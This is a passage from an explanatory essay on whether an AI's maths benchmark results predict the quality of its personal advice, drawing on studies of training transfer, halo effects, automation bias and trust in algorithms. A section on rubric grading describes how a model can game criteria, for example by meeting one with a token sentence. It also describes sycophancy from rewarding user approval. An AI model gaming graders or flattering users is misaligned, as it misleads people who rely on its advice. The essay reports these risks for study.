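| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
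| HaluEval (recognising invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The two copies ended up almost equally good at competition maths, but the one trained by imitation became much worse at following instructions and recognising invented facts. This difference would not have been apparent from their AIME scores alone. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 20 models that other developers had trained to reason. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other skills, while those trained by imitation often lost some.

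Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model less. They compared each copy's internal activity and choice of words with the original's. The copy trained by reinforcement had changed less on both measures, and its word use had changed most in logical connectives such as "But" and "So". The copy trained by imitation had also changed how it used many words that were irrelevant to the problem.

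This is good evidence that some of what a model gains from maths training carries over, but the amount varies widely by task. Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index. For each test they divide the gain by the starting score, then average these relative gains over a group of tests and divide by the same average for maths. A test with a very low starting score can dominate such an average. The copy trained by reinforcement gets 79.6% for other reasoning tasks, but the planning test alone accounts for nearly nine tenths of the relative gains in that group, and without it the index would be about 15%. CoQA, where the model also started at about 10%, likewise dominates the index for tasks that need little reasoning. The original model may have done badly on those two tests partly because it had not learned to answer in the expected form, in which case some of the gain came from learning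 the form.

HeadQA, a healthcare exam, is probably the closest of these tests to a subject on which people seek advice. The model gained 2.6 points on it, while its competition maths score rose by 42.7. The small gain is not surprising, because the exam depends on knowledge that maths problems don't contain. The experiment used one fairly small model, and the leading developers train on many subjects at once. Their models may therefore be much better than this one outside maths, but if so, the maths training is not the only reason.

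### Grading answers against written criteria

Developers also have a more direct way to train for subjects with no answer key. They can have experts write a list of criteria for each question, often called a rubric, and use a second AI model to judge which criteria an answer meets. Suppose a counsellor writes three for the programmer's question about leaving her husband:

- the answer asks whether she is safe at home (3 points);
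- it acknowledges that it has heard only her side (2 points);
- it covers what separation would mean for her housing and money (1 point).

An answer that meets the first and third criteria gets 4 points out of 6, or 0.67. The training software then does what it does in maths and makes high-scoring answers more probable. In general, if criterion $i$ is worth $w_i$ points and the grading model sets $s_i$ to 1 when the answer meets it and to 0 otherwise, the reward is

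$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

So the training rewards answers that the grading model rates as having the features on the list. This can be valuable, because a counsellor can recognise a serious fault in an answer like this one, such as failing to ask about violence at home, without knowing how the marriage will turn out. The criteria also make advice meet more of Wei's conditions for a verifiable task, because a program can score many answers quickly and rank them from better to worse.

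The criteria do not ensure that the score reflects the quality of the advice. A model could earn the two points for acknowledging the husband's side with one sentence, then take the wife's side for four paragraphs. The counsellor can add a criterion against that, but must first think of the problem. A human grader may also prefer a confident, well-organised answer that agrees with her own views about marriage, and a grading model trained on people's preferences can learn the same preferences. Giving too much weight to users' approval can make a model flatter them, as happened with the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew.

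If a developer uses similar criteria to train a model to give advice and to test it, its advice score will rise whether its advice has improved or it has only learned to produce what the grader rewards. Maths and advice scores could then rise together over several generations of models, and so correlate strongly, even if the people who took the advice were no better off.

### From a correlation to a chance of good advice

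Suppose, though, that we had a sound measure of the quality of advice and knew how it correlated with maths. We would still have to work out whether a given model's advice was good enough. Measure both skills in standard deviations from the average model, and suppose that a model is 2 above average in maths, while advice is adequate from 1 above average upwards. Suppose also that the two skills are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and that, among models with the same maths score, advice scores follow one too. If the correlation is $\rho$, the advice score of a model with maths score $m$ has mean $\rho m$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The chance that it reaches a standard $a$ is

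$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho m - a}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

With a correlation of 0.8, the expected advice score is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the standard deviation is 0.6. The standard of 1 is then exactly one standard deviation below the expected score, so the chance of adequate advice is about 84%. With a correlation of 0.3, the expected score is 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.95, and the chance is about 34%. The table adds two other correlations and two other standards for the same model:

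| Correlation | Expected advice score | Chance if adequate means 0 | Chance if adequate means 1 | Chance if adequate means 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 74% | 34% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | over 99% | 84% | 25% |

Even a weak correlation makes the maths result some evidence about the quality of advice, so ignoring it entirely is a mistake. If adequate advice requires a score of at least 1, a correlation of 0.3 raises the chance of adequate advice from 16% to 34%. That is still too low to rely on when deciding whether to end a marriage. The expected advice score is also below the maths score in every row, so anyone who assumes that a model is as far ahead in advice as in maths will trust it too much.

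The choice of standard matters as much as the correlation, and a table of benchmark scores can't provide it. Correlations describe how models rank against each other. If every current model gave bad advice about marriages, the best at maths might still give the least bad advice, and the correlation could be 0.8 or higher. In the example, bad advice from every model would mean that the standard is far above the average model. With a standard of 3, a correlation of 0.8 leaves only about a 1% chance of meeting it. Someone has to examine the advice itself to find out where the standard lies.

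The bell-curve assumption is also doubtful. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the average score on one test of school mathematics was 18%, but half the models scored below 9%, so a minority of strong models pulled the average up. Scores on the history tests were spread far more evenly than a bell curve. An unusually strong maths model is also at the edge of the data, where there are few other models to compare it with and the formula is least reliable. The percentages are best used to see how fast confidence should fall as the correlation falls.

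### Knowing the average but not the weak spots

A model can give good advice on average and still answer a particular question badly. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) works out what a user loses by knowing only the average quality of a model's answers. "Jagged" refers to uneven performance on tasks that look equally hard to people.

His simplest example is a bridge. The pylons are tasks the AI gets right, and the planks between them are guesses, which sag more the longer they are. The bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average she experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If she considers anything over 6 metres unsafe, she will wrongly decide to cross if she relies on the engineer's average. Statisticians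 call this the inspection paradox. The same thing happens when a benchmark has too many questions from areas the AI's training covered densely.

In the full model, tasks lie along a line. The AI has the right answer at scattered points, with an average of $\lambda$ points per unit of length, and it fills the gaps by drawing a straight line from each known answer to the next. Gans assumes that the true answer wanders at random between those points, so the expected squared error is close to zero near a known point and largest in the middle of a long gap. For a task picked at random, it averages $1/(3\lambda)$. A user gains 1 from a perfect answer and loses value in proportion to the error:

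$$\text{value} = 1 - \frac{\text{expected squared error}}{q}$$

Here $q$ is the largest error the user can tolerate before she would do better without the AI. It is small when mistakes are harmful or hard to check. If she knows only the average error, she must accept every answer or none, so using the AI is worthwhile only if $q$ is at least $1/(3\lambda)$. If she could see the expected error for each task, she would accept the good answers and ignore the rest, and would always gain something.

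Knowing where an AI is reliable can make a large difference. When $q$ is $1/(3\lambda)$, a user who accepts every answer gains nothing on average, because the bad answers cancel out the good ones. By Gans's formula, a user who could see where the same AI was reliable would get about a third of the value of perfect answers. When $q$ is lower, the first user should refuse the AI altogether, so she loses the answers that would have helped her.

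The problem persists in better models. If engineers double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres and the bridge becomes safer, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Likewise, doubling $\lambda$ halves the average error but leaves the errors just as uneven relative to that average. This would help explain how benchmark scores can climb while users still run into surprising mistakes.

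Gans chose his assumptions to make the mathematics tractable, and real tasks don't lie along a line. His assumption that users' tasks are spread evenly along it may also be too pessimistic. If people mostly ask common questions, and the training text is densest around those questions, they will meet the long gaps less often than in the model. The programmer's question is common in its general form, since people have written about leaving a husband for centuries. But the details of her own marriage may put her question in a gap, and she can't tell from the answer whether they do.

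The programmer could try to learn from experience where the assistant is reliable. Gans finds that such learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply from one task to the next, even for users who find out how good the answers were. The programmer can see whether her payroll script works, but she will hardly ever find out whether the advice about her husband was good.

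## Halo effect, automation bias and other reasons for trusting a machine

The programmer should trust an assistant's advice about her husband only as far as the advice is good, but her actual trust also depends on habits of judgement that psychologists were studying long before chatbots existed. Some of these habits would lead her to trust the advice because the assistant writes good code. Others would lead her to follow or ignore the advice regardless of what she thought of the code.

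### Ratings that rise and fall together

Thorndike (1920) found a halo effect in the ratings that army officers gave their subordinates. The officers had to score physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character separately, with emphatic instructions to judge each one independently. Yet in one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated at 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Thorndike thought these correlations were too high and too even. Intelligence may well be related to leadership, but it is hard to see why it should be almost as closely related to physique. He concluded that judges thought of a man as good or poor in general and let that feeling influence every score.

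Another of Thorndike's figures is closer to the case of maths and advice because it involves a technical skill. According to *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, he found an average correlation of 0.67, across eight judges, between ratings of an officer's general ability and ratings of his flying. Flying well may have made a man look like a better officer, being a good officer may have made him look like a better flyer, or the better officers may actually have flown better.

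Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, point out that a correlation between ratings of personality and looks can't show that the halo effect exists. People with pleasant personalities might be better looking on average. Raters' tastes can also produce a correlation. A football player may like hearty men and admire brawn, while a drama student likes wit and admires a lean face. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to have lean faces, both raters will find the men they like handsome, without either judgement influencing the other.

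In an experiment, Nisbett and Wilson showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a psychology instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked accent. Half saw a version in which he was friendly and enthusiastic. The others saw him answer the same questions coldly, saying for example that he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. On an eight-point scale, students rated how much they liked him at an average of 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. Most who saw the warm version found his physical appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold one found it irritating. About half of those who saw the warm version liked his accent, but very few of the others did.

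To check whether he had smiled more in the warm version, the researchers showed both versions to another 34 students with the sound off. These students rated his looks and mannerisms almost identically in both, so the difference in the main experiment came from what he said.

The students were also wrong about their own reasoning. Most of those asked whether liking the instructor had affected their other ratings said it had not. Students who saw the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. If people know as little about why they trust an AI, asking them whether its maths results influenced them will not reveal much.

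Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak form of the halo effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people who like someone guess that the qualities they know little about are also good. In the strong form, their liking changes how they judge something in front of them, such as an accent. They also cite an experiment by Landy and Sigall (1974) in which male students gave the same essay higher marks if they believed an attractive woman had written it. The difference was especially large for a poor essay.

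These experiments varied warmth and looks, neither of which is a technical skill. *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* describes an experiment that also varied a lecturer's subject. Students who expected him to be warm rated him a more effective teacher, but it made no difference whether the experimenters introduced him as a professor of physical education or of social psychology. An AI assistant's friendly tone might likewise increase trust in its advice more than a gold medal in mathematics does, though the medal is a much stronger signal of ability than a lecturer's department.

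### Telling a halo from a reasonable inference

Suppose an experimenter gives two groups the same marriage advice from an AI, and tells only one group that the AI won gold at the mathematical olympiad. If that group rates the advice higher on average, and the groups are large and randomly assigned, hearing about the medal probably caused the difference. But the higher rating isn't necessarily a mistake, since even a weak correlation between skill in maths and skill in giving advice makes the medal some evidence that the advice is good.

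The right weight for the medal also depends on how well the reader can judge the page for herself. Take the bell-curve example again, with a model $m$ standard deviations above average in maths and a correlation of $\rho$ between the two skills. Suppose that her own reading gives her an estimate $s$ of the quality of the advice, which is right on average but has an error variance of $v$. Her best overall estimate is

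$$\hat{q} = \frac{v\,\rho m + (1-\rho^2)\,s}{v + 1 - \rho^2}$$

Suppose the model is 2 standard deviations above average in maths, the correlation is 0.3, and she judges the advice to be average, so $s$ is 0. The medal should raise her rating of the advice from 0 to about 0.6 if she has no idea how to judge such a page, to 0.31 if $v$ is 1, and to only 0.06 if $v$ is 0.1. Raising it by a full standard deviation would be too much in all three cases.

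Because the true correlation is unknown, nobody can say exactly how large a rise in ratings is reasonable. But an experimenter can look for rises that would be hard to justify whatever the correlation is. Readers can see for themselves whether the page is clearly written and whether it considers the husband's side. If the medal raises those ratings much, it is affecting them in the same way that the Belgian's warmth affected ratings of his accent.

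Comparing topics would help too. Someone reasoning from the medal should trust the AI more with a tax calculation but only a little more with a family quarrel. A halo would tend to raise trust in both by similar amounts, like Thorndike's suspiciously even correlations. The experimenter could also tell some readers that maths scores had proved useless for predicting the quality of advice. Extra trust based on an inference should then disappear, but extra trust from a halo might remain. The robot experiment by Soh and colleagues can't distinguish inference from a halo, because a robot that picks up objects well may really be better at finding its way around.

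A survey of ordinary users would be even weaker evidence. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, call the actual correlation between people's qualities "true halo", and the effect of a rater's general impression "halo error". In the experiment reported in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the true correlations varied widely. Only extreme differences reliably changed the correlations in the ratings. So if users who admire ChatGPT's maths also admire its advice, we can't tell from that alone whether the two skills go together. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) urges applied researchers to stop using such measures of halo as outcomes, because true and illusory halo are so hard to separate.

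### Following a machine that one doubts

Automation bias affects how people act on a machine's recommendations, and it can occur even when they underrate the machine. It produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine failed to report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

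Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA, with 80 students who operated a simplified flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and they pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

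| Average result | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 0.18 (3%) | 2.44 (41%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | – | 3.92 (65%) |

The students with the aid did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses where it worked and losing about 6 where it failed. But nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, even though the gauges or the map on the same screen contradicted each one.

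The students relied too much on the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. On average they estimated that it announced events about 81% of the time and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure for both was 94%. A halo effect would have raised their estimates. Their sense of responsibility seems more relevant, since students who felt that the aid had taken over the job of watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. That is a correlation, so those students may have been less careful to begin with.

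In another experiment in Skitka's report, 48 students worked alone and 96 in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of the 6 unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the 6 wrong instructions (54%). Working in pairs made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. Training made some difference. Students who heard only that they could check the aid followed 3.84 wrong instructions. Those told that they must check it followed 3.31, which was not reliably fewer. A group that also learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed 2.59, but missed as many events as the others. If this carries over to AI assistants, a label such as "check important information" will do little, and even a proper explanation won't help people notice what the assistant left out.

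Professional pilots show automation bias too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots used to highly automated cockpits and found that making them more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. When the pilots explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" signals that had never appeared.

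An operator can miss an event without being lazy or trusting the machine too much. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that errors blamed on complacency may come from complicated decisions under uncertainty, which vary with the case, the operator's skill and the machine's design. If the aid is usually right, a student busy with a joystick may do better to check the gauges less often. This excuses missing events better than it excuses following wrong instructions, because a student who received an instruction had only to check one gauge.

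Personal advice from an assistant can lead to the same errors. If the assistant never asks the programmer whether she is safe at home, and she therefore doesn't mention it, that is an error of omission. If she leaves her marriage on its recommendation and ignores what her sister has seen, she may be making an error of commission. Skitka could count the errors because the gauges showed the right answer, but the programmer has no gauge to check the advice against.

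### Preferring a person, or a machine

People can also give machines too little credit. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, describe the experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) that first demonstrated algorithm aversion. Participants chose whether to bet on a human's predictions or an algorithm's after seeing different combinations of the two make predictions, and those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes avoided betting on it. de Jong (2020), in *Algorithmic appreciation or aversion*, adds that people lose far less trust when they see a human make a similar mistake.

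The opposite result came from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*. They asked people to make estimates and forecasts, and measured how far each person moved towards a piece of advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Someone who first guesses 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 120 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Companies were assuming the reverse. Logg and colleagues mention Stitch Fix, a clothing service that chose clothes with algorithms but put a personal note from a stylist in every parcel.

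The two results may be compatible, because people may start out trusting an algorithm and turn against it once they see it fail. A wrong total in the payroll script could then put the programmer off the assistant altogether. But she might never see its advice about her husband fail, so her initial trust in that advice could last indefinitely.

Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. Their evidence includes four online experiments with over 1,400 people and two field studies with over 56,000. According to Bo and colleagues, participants who rated 26 tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending music, trusted a human expert more than an algorithm for 77% of them. Most people would consider leaving a husband a subjective decision, so these findings predict that an AI's maths medal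 will do little to raise their trust in its marriage advice, and they may even trust that advice too little.

That prediction is less certain than it seems, because people's views of how objective a task is can change. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a summary of the research, describes two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. One just mentioned the advice, while the other claimed that studies show objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date. More people clicked on the second. Clicking on an advertisement is a much smaller commitment than choosing a partner on an algorithm's advice, but a reputation for mathematics could work in the same way, by making decisions about marriage seem to have a calculable answer. Castelo and colleagues also found that people used algorithms more for subjective tasks when the algorithms'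 emotions seemed more human. Chatbots that reply sympathetically seem much more human in this way than the algorithms of 2019 did.

More recent evidence is mixed. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. But subjective economic questions are much less personal than questions about a marriage, where people could still be averse to an algorithm's advice.

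Asking an AI whether to trust AI doesn't help much either. Bo and colleagues tested eight language models on versions of the Castelo and Dietvorst experiments. When asked directly, all eight gave human experts higher average trust ratings than algorithms. But when shown ten predictions each from a human and an algorithm and told to bet $100 on one of them, the models chose the algorithm more often, although the human was the better predictor in half the trials. For predicting students' performance, they bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time. In these models, which date from 2024, stated trust was a poor guide to choice, though current models may behave differently.

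### Wording, access and distrust of people

People may follow an AI's advice for reasons unrelated to its technical record. One is that the advice is usually fluent and confident. Fluency is some evidence of knowledge in a human adviser, because most people hesitate when they don't know a subject well. But a language model can write as smoothly about a marriage it knows almost nothing about as about a standard algebra problem. An assistant may also gain trust through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

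An experimenter could separate the effect of wording from a halo effect by changing one at a time. If readers trust the same advice less when it is rewritten in hesitant, clumsy sentences, with no mention of the AI's maths record, then the wording accounted for part of their trust. If they trust identical text more after learning that the AI won a gold medal in maths, the wording can't explain the increase. Comparing users of a strong model with users of a weak one wouldn't separate the two effects, because the model that is better at maths probably writes better too.

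People may rely on an AI because it is cheap and always available, even if they don't trust it. An assistant answers at two in the morning for little or nothing, while a counsellor charges by the hour and may have a waiting list. The users in Anthropic's study who couldn't reach or afford a professional might have thought Claude's advice mediocre but better than none. Researchers could test this by offering users a free counsellor that same night, without telling them anything new about the AI. If most users switch but their ratings of the AI stay the same, access was the main reason they relied on it. If there is a halo effect, more of them should stay with the AI after hearing about its success in mathematics, even with the counsellor available.

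People may also turn to an AI because they distrust other people. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They asked 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia whether they would turn to an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest for guidance in each of 30 situations. These ranged from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on someone. Students chose adults 35% of the time, AI 28% and peers 25%. In a group of nine mainly factual situations, they chose AI 74% of the time. They favoured adults and peers in the other 21, much as Castelo's finding would predict.

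The researchers then took three of the situations in which students preferred AI and tried to predict who would choose it. Students with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI, but the predictions were poor, scoring 0.61, 0.54 and 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The format may also have produced some of the pattern, because students had to pick one of five advisers. A student who distrusted the three human advisers had only AI and a voice assistant left, even if she thought no better of AI than her classmates did.

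A better test would tell some people about a counsellor's serious mistakes and others about the AI's maths results, then ask them all to choose between advisers and to rate the AI separately. If deferred trust is the cause, the counsellor's mistakes should move people towards the AI although they have learned nothing about it. If technical skill creates a halo, the maths results should raise ratings of the AI's advice even among people who trust their counsellor completely.

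## How people judge an AI on one task from its results on another

Several research teams have studied how seeing an AI's results on one task changes people's expectations of it on another. Their studies show how much those expectations change and which results change them most. The findings apply only indirectly to the programmer and her husband, because the tasks were mostly trivia, school mathematics, grammar and diagrams, where answers are right or wrong.

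### Expecting one intelligence

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and another contestant's. For half of the workers, the other contestant was a real person who had taken the quiz earlier, and for the rest it was an "AI system". The researchers picked language models that were about as accurate as those people on each topic, so a fair judge would have rated the two about equally.

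A third of the participants never saw the true scores. On average, they rated the AI 3.0 points out of 12 above themselves, but another person only 0.8 points above. The rest saw the true scores after every set and adjusted their ratings mostly within the first four to six sets. Even after all 16 sets, they rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person.

To find out whether participants credited the AI with one ability or several, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, the mathematics behind many standardised school tests. Like the formula for Epoch AI's index, it predicts scores from the gap between a contestant's ability, $a$, and the difficulty of the questions, $d$. The chance of a right answer is

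$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

If ability is 1 above difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 73%, or about 9 correct answers out of 12 questions. Examiners use real scores to find the abilities and difficulties that fit them best. Kelly and colleagues did this with the scores that participants had guessed, to estimate how able each participant believed the contestant was. They fitted one version with a single ability per contestant and one with a separate ability for each topic, then checked which better predicted guesses they had left out of the fitting.

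The version with separate abilities predicted better for both AI and human contestants, so participants noticed that the AI was stronger on some topics than on others. But they expected its abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's, even when they had seen the scores. For example, after the first round, those judging a weak AI lowered their estimates on all four topics by similar amounts, although they had already underestimated it on maths and video games. It got 62.5% of the maths questions right and 29% of the art questions. In Lee and See's terms, their trust in the AI had lower functional specificity than their trust in a person.

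Participants who assumed that a single system was answering may have been reasonable to expect its results on different topics to correlate. Ilić and Gignac found that language models' scores on different tests correlate more strongly than people's. The "AI system" in this experiment was unusual, because the researchers had assembled it from several models, using whichever matched the human scores on each topic. Participants' failure to correct their expectation is harder to defend, though they saw only four scores per topic.

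### How much carries over

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how much people's judgment of an AI on one task carries over to another. They had 240 Americans do three tasks in random order with what seemed to be one AI assistant. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time about grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day's travel, and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

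Participants whose belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues count this as irrational, on the grounds that a rational user would start afresh on an unrelated task. That is true only if an AI's accuracy on one task says nothing about its accuracy on another. Suppose that accuracy on the two tasks correlates at $\rho$ across AI models and varies equally on both. In the bell-curve case, a rational user's belief about the new task would be

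$$b_{\text{new}} = \mu_{\text{new}} + \rho\,(b_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{old}})$$

where the two $\mu$s are the average accuracies of AI models on the two tasks. A belief 10 points higher about the old task should then raise the new belief by $10\rho$ points. If $\rho$ is between 0.3 and 0.4, the participants carried over the right amount. If it is 0.68, the correlation that Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories, they carried over too little. The experiment can't tell us which is right, because the researchers set the accuracies themselves.

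The AI's performance on one task may not have caused all of the 3 to 4 point change on the next. Someone who is optimistic about AI will tend to rate it highly on every task, whatever she has seen it do. When the researchers compared each participant's beliefs only with her own on other tasks, the carry-over fell to 0.4 points and could have been due to chance. That comparison probably underestimates the carry-over. A participant who happened to have a high opinion of the AI at the start of her second task would tend to have one at the end too, so her opinion at the start of the third would look like a fall.

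The AI's real accuracy on the previous task is a better clue, because the order of tasks was random and so that accuracy didn't depend on how optimistic a participant was. When the AI had been 10 points more accurate on the last task, participants began the next with a belief only 0.9 points higher. By that estimate, someone who had just seen the AI get 90% of the picture questions right would start about 5 points higher than someone who had just seen it get 30% of the grammar questions right.

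The effect may be small partly because participants were slow to learn from the AI's results at all. Before each task they said what they would believe if its next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. From this the researchers worked out $n_0$, the number of earlier observations that a participant's opinion was worth. By Bayes' rule, the change in belief after the $t$th answer should be

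$$\Delta b = \frac{f - m}{n_0 + t}$$

where $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $m$ is what a perfect Bayesian would have believed just before it. Someone who starts out thinking the AI is right 60% of the time, with an opinion worth four observations, should raise her estimate by 0.4/5, or 8 points, after one right answer. Participants moved about half as far as the formula requires. Some of the shortfall could come from errors in measuring $n_0$, which would make learning look slower than it was.

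Beliefs about the AI affected how often people relied on it. A belief 10 points higher raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about 20%, which would take someone from handing over 50% of the questions to about 55%. The 5-point gap between beliefs after the picture task and beliefs after the grammar task would raise that share only from 50% to about 52%. This is a rough calculation from two separate estimates, but it suggests that even a very large difference in the AI's accuracy on one task did little to change how much people relied on it for the next.

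Confidence in one's own answers had the opposite effect. Of two people who believed in the AI equally, the one who was 10 points more confident in herself had about 14% lower odds of handing over the question. If this is also true of personal decisions, the programmer may rely on the assistant for advice about her marriage because she doubts her own judgement, regardless of what she thinks of its code.

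People may also infer less from an AI's result on one task about its ability on another when the tasks seem unrelated. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan asked people to estimate how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its response to a different question and asked for a new estimate. The researchers use the term "human generalisation function" for how people form a belief about one question from the model's response to another. They collected 18,972 such judgements, with questions from 79 tasks in fields such as law, mathematics and literature.

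For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't change their estimate. A program trained on the judgements could predict fairly well which pairs would change people's minds. For example, it predicted that a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect expectations in arithmetic, but that a mistake in chemistry would affect expectations about metabolism. It put the average chance of a change at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

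On this evidence, one correct sum would probably not raise the programmer's trust in advice about her husband. But a single answer is weak evidence, and she has seen months of working scripts and perhaps a headline about a gold medal. Some respondents may also have left their estimates unchanged to save effort.

### Why hard problems impress people

People learn more from some successes than from others. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge an AI's results by how difficult the task would be for a person, which they call human projection. They write the difficulty that people perceive for the AI as

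$$\tilde{\delta}_A = \lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$$

where $\delta_H$ is the difficulty for people, $\delta_A$ is the real difficulty for the AI, and $\lambda$ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. At 1, people assume that the AI finds hard exactly what they do.

The item response formula shows why this matters. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be weak (ability 0) or strong (ability 2), and a user sees it attempt either an easy question (difficulty −2) or a hard one (difficulty 2).

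| What the user sees | Chance that this is the strong AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| A right answer to the easy question | 53% |
| A right answer to the hard question | 81% |
| A wrong answer to the hard question | 36% |
| A wrong answer to the easy question | 13% |

A user infers a lot about an AI's ability when it gets a hard question right or an easy one wrong. This reasoning is sound as long as the questions people find hard or easy are also hard or easy for the AI. If a question is hard only for people, the user will be far too impressed when the AI gets it right.

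To test whether people reason like this, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test to an August 2023 version of ChatGPT. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and did about as well on the questions people found hard as on the easy ones. But the 911 participants who predicted its results expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and only 65% of the hardest.

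These participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one question and revised their prediction for another, which was always hard. Based on the slope Dreyfuss and Raux estimated, a right answer to a question that adults found very hard raised their prediction about 13 points more than a right answer to a very easy one. The effect was weaker for wrong answers, which lowered predictions only about 5 points more when the question was easy than when it was hard.

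People don't judge AI exactly as they would judge a person. Another 222 participants predicted the results of a randomly chosen adult, and their predictions fell about twice as steeply with difficulty as predictions for ChatGPT. Similarly, Kelly and colleagues found that participants who thought they had done badly on a set of questions expected another person to have done badly too, but lowered their estimate for the AI much less. Dreyfuss and Raux suspect the difference arises because people think machines are better at maths. The participants with the highest opinion of the random adult made predictions very like those for ChatGPT.

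Projection would make an olympiad medal especially persuasive, since few people can solve even one of the problems. The medal is strong evidence of skill in mathematics, but Dreyfuss and Raux's model covers ability within one field, and their experiment tested only mathematics. The medal would raise the programmer's trust in the assistant's marriage advice only if she also assumed that a single ability underlies both its mathematics and its advice, as Kelly's participants partly did with trivia.

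A newer experiment did not find the effect in how much people bid to use an AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI's attempts at ten diagrams. The AI made one, three or five mistakes, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on further diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. They paid a randomly drawn price if their bid was at least that high, so they had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the AI was worth.

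The average bid was 27 cents after one mistake, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the mistakes were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind an AI that fails in unfamiliar ways if they can clearly see where it fails. People rely on pocket calculators for arithmetic, for example, even though calculators are very unlike people. The diagrams in this experiment were roughly ordered by complexity, which made the pattern of mistakes easy to spot.

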